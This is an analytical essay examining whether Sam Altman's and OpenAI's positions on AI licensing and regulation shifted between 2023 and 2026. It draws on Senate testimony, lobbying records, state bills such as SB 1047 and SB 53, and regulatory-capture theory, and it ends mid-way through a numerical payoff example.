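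Schatz gave Altman the clearest chance to keep part of his old position by setting aside European-style approval and asking whether self-regulation was enough. Altman could have called for compulsory tests of the most dangerous models without contradicting anything he had told Cruz, but he named no such rule.

### Brad Smith's two testimonies

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also appeared before both committees. He testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 12 September 2023, four months after Altman. Blumenthal and Hawley had just published a framework for AI legislation that included a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Smith supported it, and wanted licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses of AI, with an independent agency that had real power to oversee them.

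Like Altman, Smith was telling the subcommittee's leaders what they wanted to hear. But Microsoft had committed itself to licensing in writing before Blumenthal questioned Smith. Its May 2023 plan proposed a new agency and licenses for highly capable models and for the large data centers that run them.

In May 2025 Smith agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz about prior approval. He added that the country had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including at state level, because they would slow innovation. A license that a company must obtain before releasing an advanced model is a pre-approval requirement. Smith's two positions, like Altman's, are compatible if in 2025 each man meant to exempt the most powerful models, but neither mentioned such an exemption.

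Smith's shift makes it less likely that the explanation lies only inside OpenAI. Microsoft had a different chief executive, different safety staff and a much older relationship with Washington, yet its testimony moved in the same direction over roughly the same period. Several outside causes could have affected both companies:

- The new administration and Senate majority opposed licensing, so supporting it had become politically expensive.
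- Strong Chinese models made any delay before release look more dangerous.
- Both companies had much more money at stake in releasing AI products quickly.
- Two years of trying to design tests and rules may have convinced people in the industry that licensing would work badly.

Only the political cause concerns the audience. The money at stake could well have made safety arguments less influential at both companies at once, so a common cause outside OpenAI doesn't show that safety was as influential inside it as before. It does count against explanations specific to OpenAI, such as a change in Altman's personal views or the departure of particular employees.

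Microsoft is also a poor control because its business was so closely tied to OpenAI's. Smith told Hickenlooper that the two companies had a joint safety board that decided whether a model was safe to deploy. Companies that share products and regulators are likely to discuss what to tell Congress. If two independent companies had made the same shift, that would be much stronger evidence of an outside cause.

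Smith's closing remark about federal "pre-release reviews" suggests that he also kept more of his earlier position than Altman did. Cruz, whose last question had prompted the remark, could have followed up but did not object, so an executive could mention government review of new models to the 2025 committee without visible consequences.

### Altman's own explanation

Altman gave his fullest account of the change in April 2025, when Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed him on stage in Vancouver. Anderson asked him directly about the agency he had proposed to the Senate; no senator did so the following month. Altman said he had learned more about how government works and no longer thought the agency was quite the right proposal. He still believed that very advanced models needed outside safety testing, and that people needed some way of knowing when a model was approaching dangerous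 capabilities. He suggested that the companies themselves might create the framework for this.

The interview is the best evidence that Altman's position changed. Anderson had been pressing him about the dangers of AI, so Altman would have defended the agency if he had wanted to please him. Instead, he abandoned the idea but still supported outside tests. He did not say that he had only ever wanted licenses for a distant future, or that it was too early for them, though either would have let him keep the proposal and still oppose prior approval for current models.

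The interview also clarifies his remark to Schatz about having learned how the world works, because there he said the lesson was about government. Losing faith in government is a reasonable ground for opposing a licensing agency. Blumenthal had told him in 2023 that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures. But that loss of faith is a less obvious reason to leave outside testing to the companies, since the law could require them to hire independent testers without creating a new agency.

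His explanation doesn't rule out the influence of his audience. A chief executive who speaks at TED knows that White House officials and senators may hear about it. By April 2025 the Trump administration had been in office for nearly three months, and OpenAI was working with it on Stargate. Altman may have changed his mind about government, found the new view convenient, and had no reason to ask himself which came first. An interview from early 2024, when a Democratic administration was still extending federal oversight of AI, would be much better evidence of whether he had changed his position or was adapting to his audience.

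Altman may have changed his position on privacy as well as licensing. In 2023 he told Ossoff that a national privacy law would be good, and he thought people should at least be able to keep their data out of training and delete it easily. At the 2025 hearing, Markey told Altman that he had recently opposed privacy regulation for AI, preferring that government respond quickly as problems emerged. Markey was paraphrasing, and moved on without asking Altman to confirm it. If the paraphrase is fair, Altman had gone from wanting rules in advance to wanting a response afterward, as he had on licensing. He still told Moran the same day that privacy would become one of the most important issues in AI.

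### The verdict on premises 1 and 2

Altman's position on regulation changed between the hearings. By May 2025 he had publicly withdrawn his support for the agency he had backed in 2023, and he did not ask Congress to impose a mandatory safety requirement on frontier developers in its place. The change was narrower than the contrast between "we need an agency" and "disastrous" suggests, because he still supported outside testing, protections for children and rules against harmful uses such as deepfakes.

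Premise 2, that the difference in audience does not explain the change, is only partly true. The audience probably explains the prominence of China, much of the drop in references to safety, and the force of the word "disastrous", which Altman used in reply to a question designed to draw out that kind of answer. It doesn't easily explain why he dropped his support for the agency under questioning from Anderson, why he was less enthusiastic than three other executives about NIST, or why he offered Schatz no substitute for licensing. Those answers suggest a real change in the rules he was willing to support. Microsoft's similar shift suggests that much of the reason lay outside OpenAI, in politics, competition or the money both companies stood to make.

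## Why a company would ask to be licensed

Premise 3 is that Altman's 2023 call for licensing expressed real concern about safety. He may have been afraid of the technology. OpenAI may also have wanted licensing to keep out rivals, or to win goodwill from lawmakers who regretted how they had handled social media. Altman could have had all three motives.

*Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026) argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of regulating their companies. This is a fair point about legislation, since a licensing law would do the same good or harm whatever Altman felt when he proposed it. But his motives matter here because premise 3 relies on the proposal as evidence of what OpenAI cared about.

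### What Altman wrote before OpenAI existed

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman was president of Y Combinator and published a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal quoted its opening line about superhuman machine intelligence. He linked the line to jobs, but the post is about extinction and never mentions jobs.

Altman thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger than a machine but was less likely to kill everyone. A machine might kill everyone without being evil, by pursuing some other goal and using up resources that people needed, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm. He wrote that surviving the development of such a machine "may not be possible".

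Altman proposed regulation a few days later in a second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which Dataconomy covered on 6 March in *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Past a certain checkpoint, the law might require companies to work only on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of their code. He thought this would require a new agency, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community".

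Altman had already proposed an agency, a threshold, checks on capabilities and outside review in 2015, so he didn't invent those parts of his 2023 proposal to protect ChatGPT. But he didn't mention licenses in 2015, and licensing was the part that critics later attacked as a barrier to entry.

In the 2015 post he also rejected an argument he would make in 2025, that regulation could let another country build superhuman AI first. He wrote that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome American companies' huge head start. By 2025 he thought the lead over China was small, so he had some reason to change his conclusion. His reasoning about government is harder to follow. In 2015 he wanted a new agency because he distrusted the existing government, but in 2025 he told Anderson that he had dropped the idea after learning more about how government works.

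Altman feared AI but still wanted to build it. In June 2015 he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. In their May 2023 post on superintelligence, OpenAI's founders argued that stopping its creation would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

Altman's fear of AI did not always lead him to favor tight control. In an early interview that the Future of Life Institute quotes on its website, he said that many AIs would probably keep the occasional bad actor in check, and that a single AI far more powerful than the rest would be more dangerous. Someone who believed that might well oppose licensing, because it could reduce the number of developers.

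Two weeks after the 2023 hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Business Insider reported that AI experts and chief executives had signed it. OpenAI had a product to protect by then, so his signature is weaker evidence of fear than the 2015 posts. Still, he publicly endorsed a concern he had avoided naming when Marcus pressed him about his worst fear.

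Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia both played down the danger of extinction from AI, which suggests that talking about it isn't simply good for business. But a company can ask for licenses even if its chief executive isn't afraid of AI. Microsoft proposed them in May 2023, and the next month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up".

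### Regulation as a barrier

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them. A rule that keeps out new competitors may cost each customer very little, so few customers bother to fight it. Each company already in the market gains a lot, so it has good reason to lobby for the rule.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that most people who discuss regulatory capture in AI have Stigler's model in mind, in which established companies support strict rules such as licensing to block newcomers. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as any policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Weak rules or no rules at all can count.

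Congress passed no licensing law, so under either definition OpenAI could at most have attempted regulatory capture in 2023. Under the broader definition, its 2025 request for light-touch regulation could also be an attempt at capture.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how rules of this kind win political support. In his example, Baptists want a law closing liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want it because it sends Sunday's customers to them. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers profit.

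The Baptists in this account are sincere, and the law may even do some good. One person can also be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. A chief executive who fears AI and whose company would profit from licensing has both reasons to ask for it.

### The critics of 2023

Altman's proposal soon drew this suspicion. Eleven days after the hearing, The Economist published *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023). In June, Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's two groups to AI in an essay. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In his account, the Bootleggers get their cartel while the Baptists wonder what went wrong.

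The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast in July 2023 that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*). He thought they wanted to make it impossible to work in AI without "fleets of lawyers", and to be protected from open-source projects as well as startups. His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

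In September 2023 the investor Bill Gurley showed an audience a headline about Altman's Senate testimony as an example of regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2023). He said established AI companies were criticizing open-source software to officials "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". On 29 October Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that DailyAI reproduced.

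SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in October that Andrew Ng, who had taught Altman at Stanford, thought some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He called the combination of that fear and burdensome licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", though he still favored "thoughtful regulation". At a summit, he said he had not expected to spend so much of the year persuading governments not to outlaw open-source software (World Economic Forum, 2023).

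Several of these critics had interests of their own. Andreessen and Gurley invested in startups. LeCun worked at Meta, which gave away its Llama models, and Andreessen sat on its board. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) described rival camps in the industry, with Meta and IBM in one and Google and Microsoft in the other, each asking for regulation that suited it. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when doing so serves their own interests.

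The critics may have been right, but their case rested mainly on who would gain from licensing. If standing to gain were enough to prove insincerity, the critics would be insincere too, because they also had a stake in the outcome.

### Would a license have kept rivals out?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a license costs $20 million a year in lawyers, audits and tests, whatever the size of the company. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, and twice the revenue of a company with $10 million. The large company may even end up $30 million better off if the rule shuts out small rivals that would have taken $50 million of its profit.

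Altman replied that his proposal exempted small developers, so the $10 million company would pay nothing. One objection is that the threshold can stay fixed while rivals grow past it. Suppose a startup trains its models with a tenth of the compute that triggers licensing and quadruples its compute every year. It would reach 40% of the threshold after one year and 160% after two, so it would face the full cost of licensing just as it began to threaten the leaders.

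The moving threshold in Altman's written answers of June 2023 partly addresses this objection, because a startup could catch up with existing models without a license and would need one only to overtake them. As the leader, OpenAI would probably have needed a license before anyone else, which makes this an odd barrier for it to design.

Altman's request for licensing looks less odd if OpenAI expected to qualify easily. He told Hawley that he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used for GPT-4, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may support regulation that requires what they already do, because it adds little to their costs and their competitors have to catch up.

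An economist at a think tank told the same researchers that the barrier theory "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The $20 million license in the example would add only 2% to the cost of such a run, and anyone who can't afford the chips is already shut out. But this argument doesn't cover developers who adapt an open model that someone else paid to train. These developers would lose their starting point if licensing stopped the original developer from publishing its model, which is what Ng and LeCun were worried about.

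Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. The sample was small and excluded current employees of companies that build general-purpose models, so the interviews are better evidence of expert opinion than of OpenAI's intentions.

### Senators who regretted social media

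In 2023 a technology company could win goodwill by asking for rules. Coons told the witnesses that Congress must not act as late on AI as it had on social media, and several colleagues said much the same. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) contrasted the senators' polite questions with the grillings that social media executives had faced. The night before the hearing, Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers, several of whom told CNBC that his comments had impressed them.

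Altman's request for licensing was well received at the 2023 hearing. Near the end, Blumenthal complained of industries that say they want rules, "but not those rules", but he thought these witnesses' willingness to take part was "genuine and authentic". Even Marcus, who had criticized OpenAI that morning, said Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting beside him. Altman's manner is some evidence that he was afraid, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

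The proposal was also an easy way to please the senators, because existing products wouldn't need a license. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former Biden administration official, told the Associated Press that fear of super-powerful systems was "a distraction" from present harms. Hawley, by contrast, wanted to let people sue AI companies, which could have affected OpenAI almost at once. Altman had published his ideas in 2015, so a wish for the senators' goodwill doesn't fully explain them, but it may explain why he presented them so readily in 2023.

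### What each motive predicts for 2025

Altman proposed no binding substitute for licensing in 2025, which is evidence that fear was not a strong influence on his policy by then, though it may have been in 2023. He had softened his public account of the danger before Trump returned to office. In a November 2023 interview he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 essay about AI's future the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. Neither statement can have been an attempt to please Cruz's committee, but OpenAI was raising money from investors in September 2024, which also gave it reason to sound optimistic.

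A company that wanted a barrier should have wanted it more in 2025, when it had far more business to protect. Giving it up therefore counts against the barrier motive, unless the barrier had lost its value. There are three reasons to think it had:

- **Open models.** An American license would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing R1 in China. If free foreign models take most of the protected business anyway, the license in the example might save OpenAI only $10 million, half of what it costs.
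- **Cost.** After DeepSeek's success, it seemed possible that rivals could stay below a compute threshold altogether.
- **Speed.** If approval delays a launch by two months, and each month costs $15 million in profit, the delay cancels the $30 million that the large company originally gained.

In 2026, open models made it even harder for licensing to keep competitors out. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, had reached the frontier. By then, OpenAI had joined Nvidia, Meta and others in a letter supporting open models.

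In October Altman told POLITICO that he wanted limits and tests only for frontier models, and opposed licenses for those a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happened as a result. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he also warned against concentrating power in the name of safety and accused Anthropic of leaning toward it. LeCun had made a similar complaint about Altman three years earlier. A barrier to competition would help OpenAI most by restricting older and open models, which are its cheap competitors, so these positions are evidence against OpenAI still wanting one, but they don't show what it wanted in 2023.

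The simplest explanation for the 2025 testimony is that Altman wanted lawmakers' goodwill, since the chairman disliked regulation and Altman asked for less of it. This explanation also predicts that he would support stricter oversight again when Washington wanted it. By July 2026 the government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, and Altman was proposing an American-led international forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

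The other two motives could also explain that proposal. More capable models had given Altman more to fear, and OpenAI could handle certification far more easily than a startup. Critics again warned of regulatory capture. In September, Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reported a charge much like Andreessen's from Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive.

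Fear and the wish for a barrier to competitors are especially hard to separate. In 2015 Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Once he ran a laboratory, he presumably counted it among the good guys, and could want an advantage over rivals for the sake of safety. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that LeCun accused the leading companies of a "superiority complex" for claiming that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. Separating the two motives would require a case where Altman supported a safety rule that held OpenAI back and helped a competitor.

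The barrier and goodwill motives are nearly as hard to distinguish using the testimony. In 2023, both gave OpenAI reason to ask for licenses. By 2025, goodwill gave it reason not to ask, and so did commercial interest if the barrier had lost its value.

Premise 3 is therefore probably true, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Altman was concerned about safety before OpenAI existed, and his concern was most likely sincere in 2023. But the evidence doesn't show that he would have asked for licenses if doing so had hurt the company or annoyed the senators, so his request isn't enough to establish that safety arguments had much influence at OpenAI in 2023.

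## What OpenAI lobbied for outside the hearing room, 2023 to 2026

Premise 4 is that OpenAI's conduct outside the hearings matched what Altman said in them. The earliest evidence comes from Europe and dates from before he first testified.

### Brussels, London and the White House

Three OpenAI employees first met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The draft placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Some lawmakers wanted to count general-purpose systems as high-risk too, regardless of how customers used them. This worried the OpenAI employees, according to the Commission's record of the meeting. Perrigo (2023) described that record in the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. TIME also published a seven-page white paper that OpenAI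 had sent to European officials in September 2022.

OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not high-risk in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work, and to rely on labeling instead. It wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to edit. It also wanted developers to be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess it.

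OpenAI got most of this in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. The text omitted the amendment and the wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, it gave developers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for similar changes, so nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced the result. The final law, adopted in 2024, added duties for the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

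The paper cost OpenAI almost nothing to write, and success spared it strict legal duties on every general-purpose product it sold in Europe.

The lobbying conflicts less with Altman's public calls for regulation than TIME suggested. OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified. He told the senators much the same thing about existing models, which he thought should not need a license. Training GPT-3 took roughly a three-hundredth of the computing power that Biden's executive order later set as its reporting threshold. Someone could consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and a license for a system that might help design a pathogen.

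Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made the better criticism that technology companies boast of their safety measures but refuse when lawmakers offer to make them a legal minimum. OpenAI had described its measures at length and suggested that they were a reason not to class its systems as high-risk. An unnamed Commission source also told Perrigo that at the June meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Altman's position was therefore not entirely new in May 2025, when he promised sensible restrictions in OpenAI's products but proposed no legal duty to have them.

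About a week after the 2023 hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, of which he had many criticisms. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, which would have meant giving up one of the richest markets in the world. The remark is still informative because Altman had just offered to accept an American license, a much heavier burden than anything the European Parliament was considering for general-purpose models. Nobody had yet drafted the licensing rule he welcomed, whereas the AI Act was nearly finished.

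In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, including by outsiders, to protect the models from theft, to share information about risks, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The government could not fine a company for breaking these promises. Altman had recommended such commitments as a first step in his June answers, and OpenAI followed his recommendation. But OpenAI was already doing much of what it promised. OpenAI (2024) later told a California state senator that the commitments had "reinforced our existing practices".

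### Two documents from before the election

Two documents from the summer of 2024 are particularly useful because they predate Trump's victory that November, so any change of position they show can't have been a response to it. Biden was still president, Democrats ran the Senate, and federal policy was moving toward more oversight.

On 25 July 2024 the Washington Post published an article by Altman about whether democratic or authoritarian governments would shape AI. He wanted stronger security at American laboratories, more data centers and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms. In 2023 he had recommended a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to the Senate, but in the article he mentioned it only as one possible model, and he did not ask for domestic licenses.

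Altman gave up nothing by publishing the article, and it is hard to trace any decision in Washington to it. It shows that rivalry with authoritarian countries had become his main theme ten months before he testified to Cruz's committee in 2025, so he did not get the theme from the committee. He had not yet used the rivalry to argue against safety rules, but OpenAI did so in California a month after the article.

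The California bill was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Cruz later criticized at the 2025 hearing. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop (McKay, *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*) and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Those two conditions would have covered roughly the same models. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs nearly $140 million. A small startup could not have reached the threshold by accident, and GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, was well below it.

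California's AI bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, take "reasonable care" to keep it from causing a catastrophe, and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. These duties resemble Altman's 2023 proposal, except that the developer would have kept the final decision on release.

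| | Altman's proposal, May 2023 | SB 1047, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above an unstated threshold, higher than existing models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
| Permission to build or release | License from a federal agency | None needed |
| Safety tests | The model must pass set tests before release | The developer tests under its own written protocol |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes, every year from 2026 |
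| Penalty | Loss of the license | Lawsuit by the attorney general |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 to oppose the bill. Wiener had already softened it, partly at the request of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Kwon supported the bill's aim of making sure that developers build and release frontier models safely, but he argued that this was a job for the federal government. He said that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that the federal government had the experts, and that California would compete with it for scarce staff. He also argued that different state laws would slow the country down, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

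Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right. Kwon objected to giving the attorney general and a new state board responsibility for the safety protocols, but he did not argue that any of the duties was too hard to meet or wouldn't reduce the danger.

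The preference for federal law is reasonable. Altman himself had proposed a federal agency, and Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats from California's delegation in Congress also opposed the bill. But if OpenAI's objection was about federal jurisdiction, it should have been supporting something comparable in Congress. In his letter, Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI backed. One would have given Congress's support to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers. The second would have funded researchers' access to computing power, and the third would have supported education in AI. None would have obliged OpenAI to test a model, submit to an audit or hold back a release. Kwon did not mention the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had published the previous September, which was much closer to what Altman had asked for.

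Two days after Kwon's letter, former OpenAI employees wrote to the governor and legislative leaders in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe, and they argued that Altman was opposing regulation now that lawmakers had a bill to vote on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic was in the same business and the same city as OpenAI, so it is hard to believe that no frontier developer could have accepted the bill.

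Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a bill based on a model's size could miss smaller models that were dangerous. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill had lost it some goodwill among safety advocates. With the veto, the company avoided yearly audits and a new ground for lawsuits over its next generation of models.

The letter is the strongest evidence so far about when the change happened. Fifteen months after Altman proposed licenses, OpenAI opposed a bill that didn't require them. Supporters of regulation still held power in Washington, so the political risk of keeping the old position cannot explain the opposition. Altman may have already been losing faith in regulation, or OpenAI may never have wanted binding rules for its own models. The European paper partly supports the second explanation.

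### Washington and Sacramento in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI answered the Trump administration's request for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. It proposed that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government through a single office be protected from state laws on the security of frontier models. It counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. It also asked for help with infrastructure and exports. On copyright, it asked to remain free to train on protected material, arguing that China would otherwise win the AI race.

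In its proposal, OpenAI asked to be exempted from some state rules and offered cooperation that it could later withdraw, so it gave up nothing. The administration's plan, published in July, recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. This fell short of preemption, which only Congress could provide in full.

On 22 May 2025, two weeks after Altman testified, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Cruz then rewrote the moratorium as a condition for states to receive certain federal broadband money. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected. On 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

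OpenAI had asked for preemption in March, and Altman had endorsed it to Cruz without committing to a "learning period". The moratorium was enough if the main aim was to avoid duties under state law. But it created no federal rules, so if Altman's request for "one federal framework" was serious, it offered less than he had asked for.

Wiener meanwhile tried again with a milder bill, SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. They don't need an audit, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

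Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, but OpenAI did not. In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models or an agreement with the federal testing institute. OpenAI had said it would sign the European code and already had an agreement with the institute, so it would have had little new to do under Lehane's suggestion. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. It lets the state accept equivalent federal rules for incident reporting, which OpenAI welcomed as a step toward harmonizing state and federal law.

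Afterward, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had supported SB 53, said OpenAI had used its legal fight with Elon Musk to subpoena his private messages about the bill. Kwon answered that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups opposing its restructuring. Both accounts could be true, and subpoenaing a bill's supporters may discourage them whatever the purpose.

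The evidence supports premise 4 well for 2025, but much less well for the period after the first hearing. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for roughly what Altman asked the Senate for in May, and in August it asked California for the same thing. In 2023, Altman kept his promise of voluntary commitments, but OpenAI opposed the binding rules that a legislature proposed in 2024. The change in his testimony therefore overstates how much OpenAI's position changed between the two hearings.

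### The company's money and Greg Brockman's

OpenAI barely had a lobbying operation when Altman first testified. From 2023 to 2025 it spent $5.01 million on federal lobbying, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts $1.76 million of that in 2024 and nearly $3 million in 2025, which leaves about $260,000 for 2023. The 2026 figure below is from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report that cites the Financial Times.

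| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.26 million | |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | Almost seven times 2023 |
| 2025 | $2.99 million | Up 70% |
| First half of 2026 | $2.22 million | Nearly double the first half of 2025 |

OpenAI's lobbying spending rose most steeply in 2024, before the election. The sums are still small. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first three months of 2026, while OpenAI spent $1 million. In 2025, OpenAI spent roughly two cents on federal lobbying for every $100 of its revenue, which was about $13 billion.

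Totals like these show how much a company lobbied, but not what it lobbied for. Companies must disclose the subjects and bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. OpenAI's subjects included data centers, copyright, cybersecurity and privacy as well as AI legislation, and lobbying on power line permits has no bearing on safety. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, considerably more than OpenAI, while asking for stricter rules. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reported from the disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

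The largest election donations connected with OpenAI came from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, not from the company. In 2025 they gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started that August with promises of more than $100 million, chiefly from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates who want one national set of AI rules and opposes those who want strict state ones.

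The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) called the super PAC "OpenAI-linked" and reported that it attacked Bores while groups affiliated with Anthropic put $10 million into supporting him. Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

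The term "OpenAI-linked" blurs an important distinction between the company and its president. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, OpenAI expressed support for it and also asked for a federal law. At the same time, its president's money was going to a group that campaigned against the law's sponsor. Anyone who counts those donations as OpenAI's policy has to explain why the company supported the law.

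The donations are better evidence about Brockman than about the company. He and his wife gave $25 million of their own money, which is more convincing than a speech. The donations suggest that one of the two people who run OpenAI cared a lot about stopping state regulation of AI. They can't show what he argued for when safety and speed conflicted inside the company.

### The slowdown Altman backed in 2026

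On 23 August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra he worried that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Less than three weeks later, he endorsed a slowdown.

On 12 September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to "pace" the most advanced models or risk disasters such as AI agents taking over the internet. Two and a half hours later Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that this had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei that day.

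*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale can be expensive, but companies do it for many reasons.

The endorsement also carried a legal risk. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss a slowdown, while Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported in September that subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued on the 18th, alleging that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

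David Sacks, a former Trump official who still advises the president, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote in a post, it would prove "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A company can refuse the dare and still be sincere, even though the dare sounds fair.

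Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both race and 8 if both slow down. A company that slows alone earns 3, and its rival earns 14. Suppose each also values the reduced danger at 4 when both slow and at 1 when only one does. Then the totals for each are:

- 10 if both race
- 12 if both slow down
- 4 for a company that slows alone, and 15 for its rival

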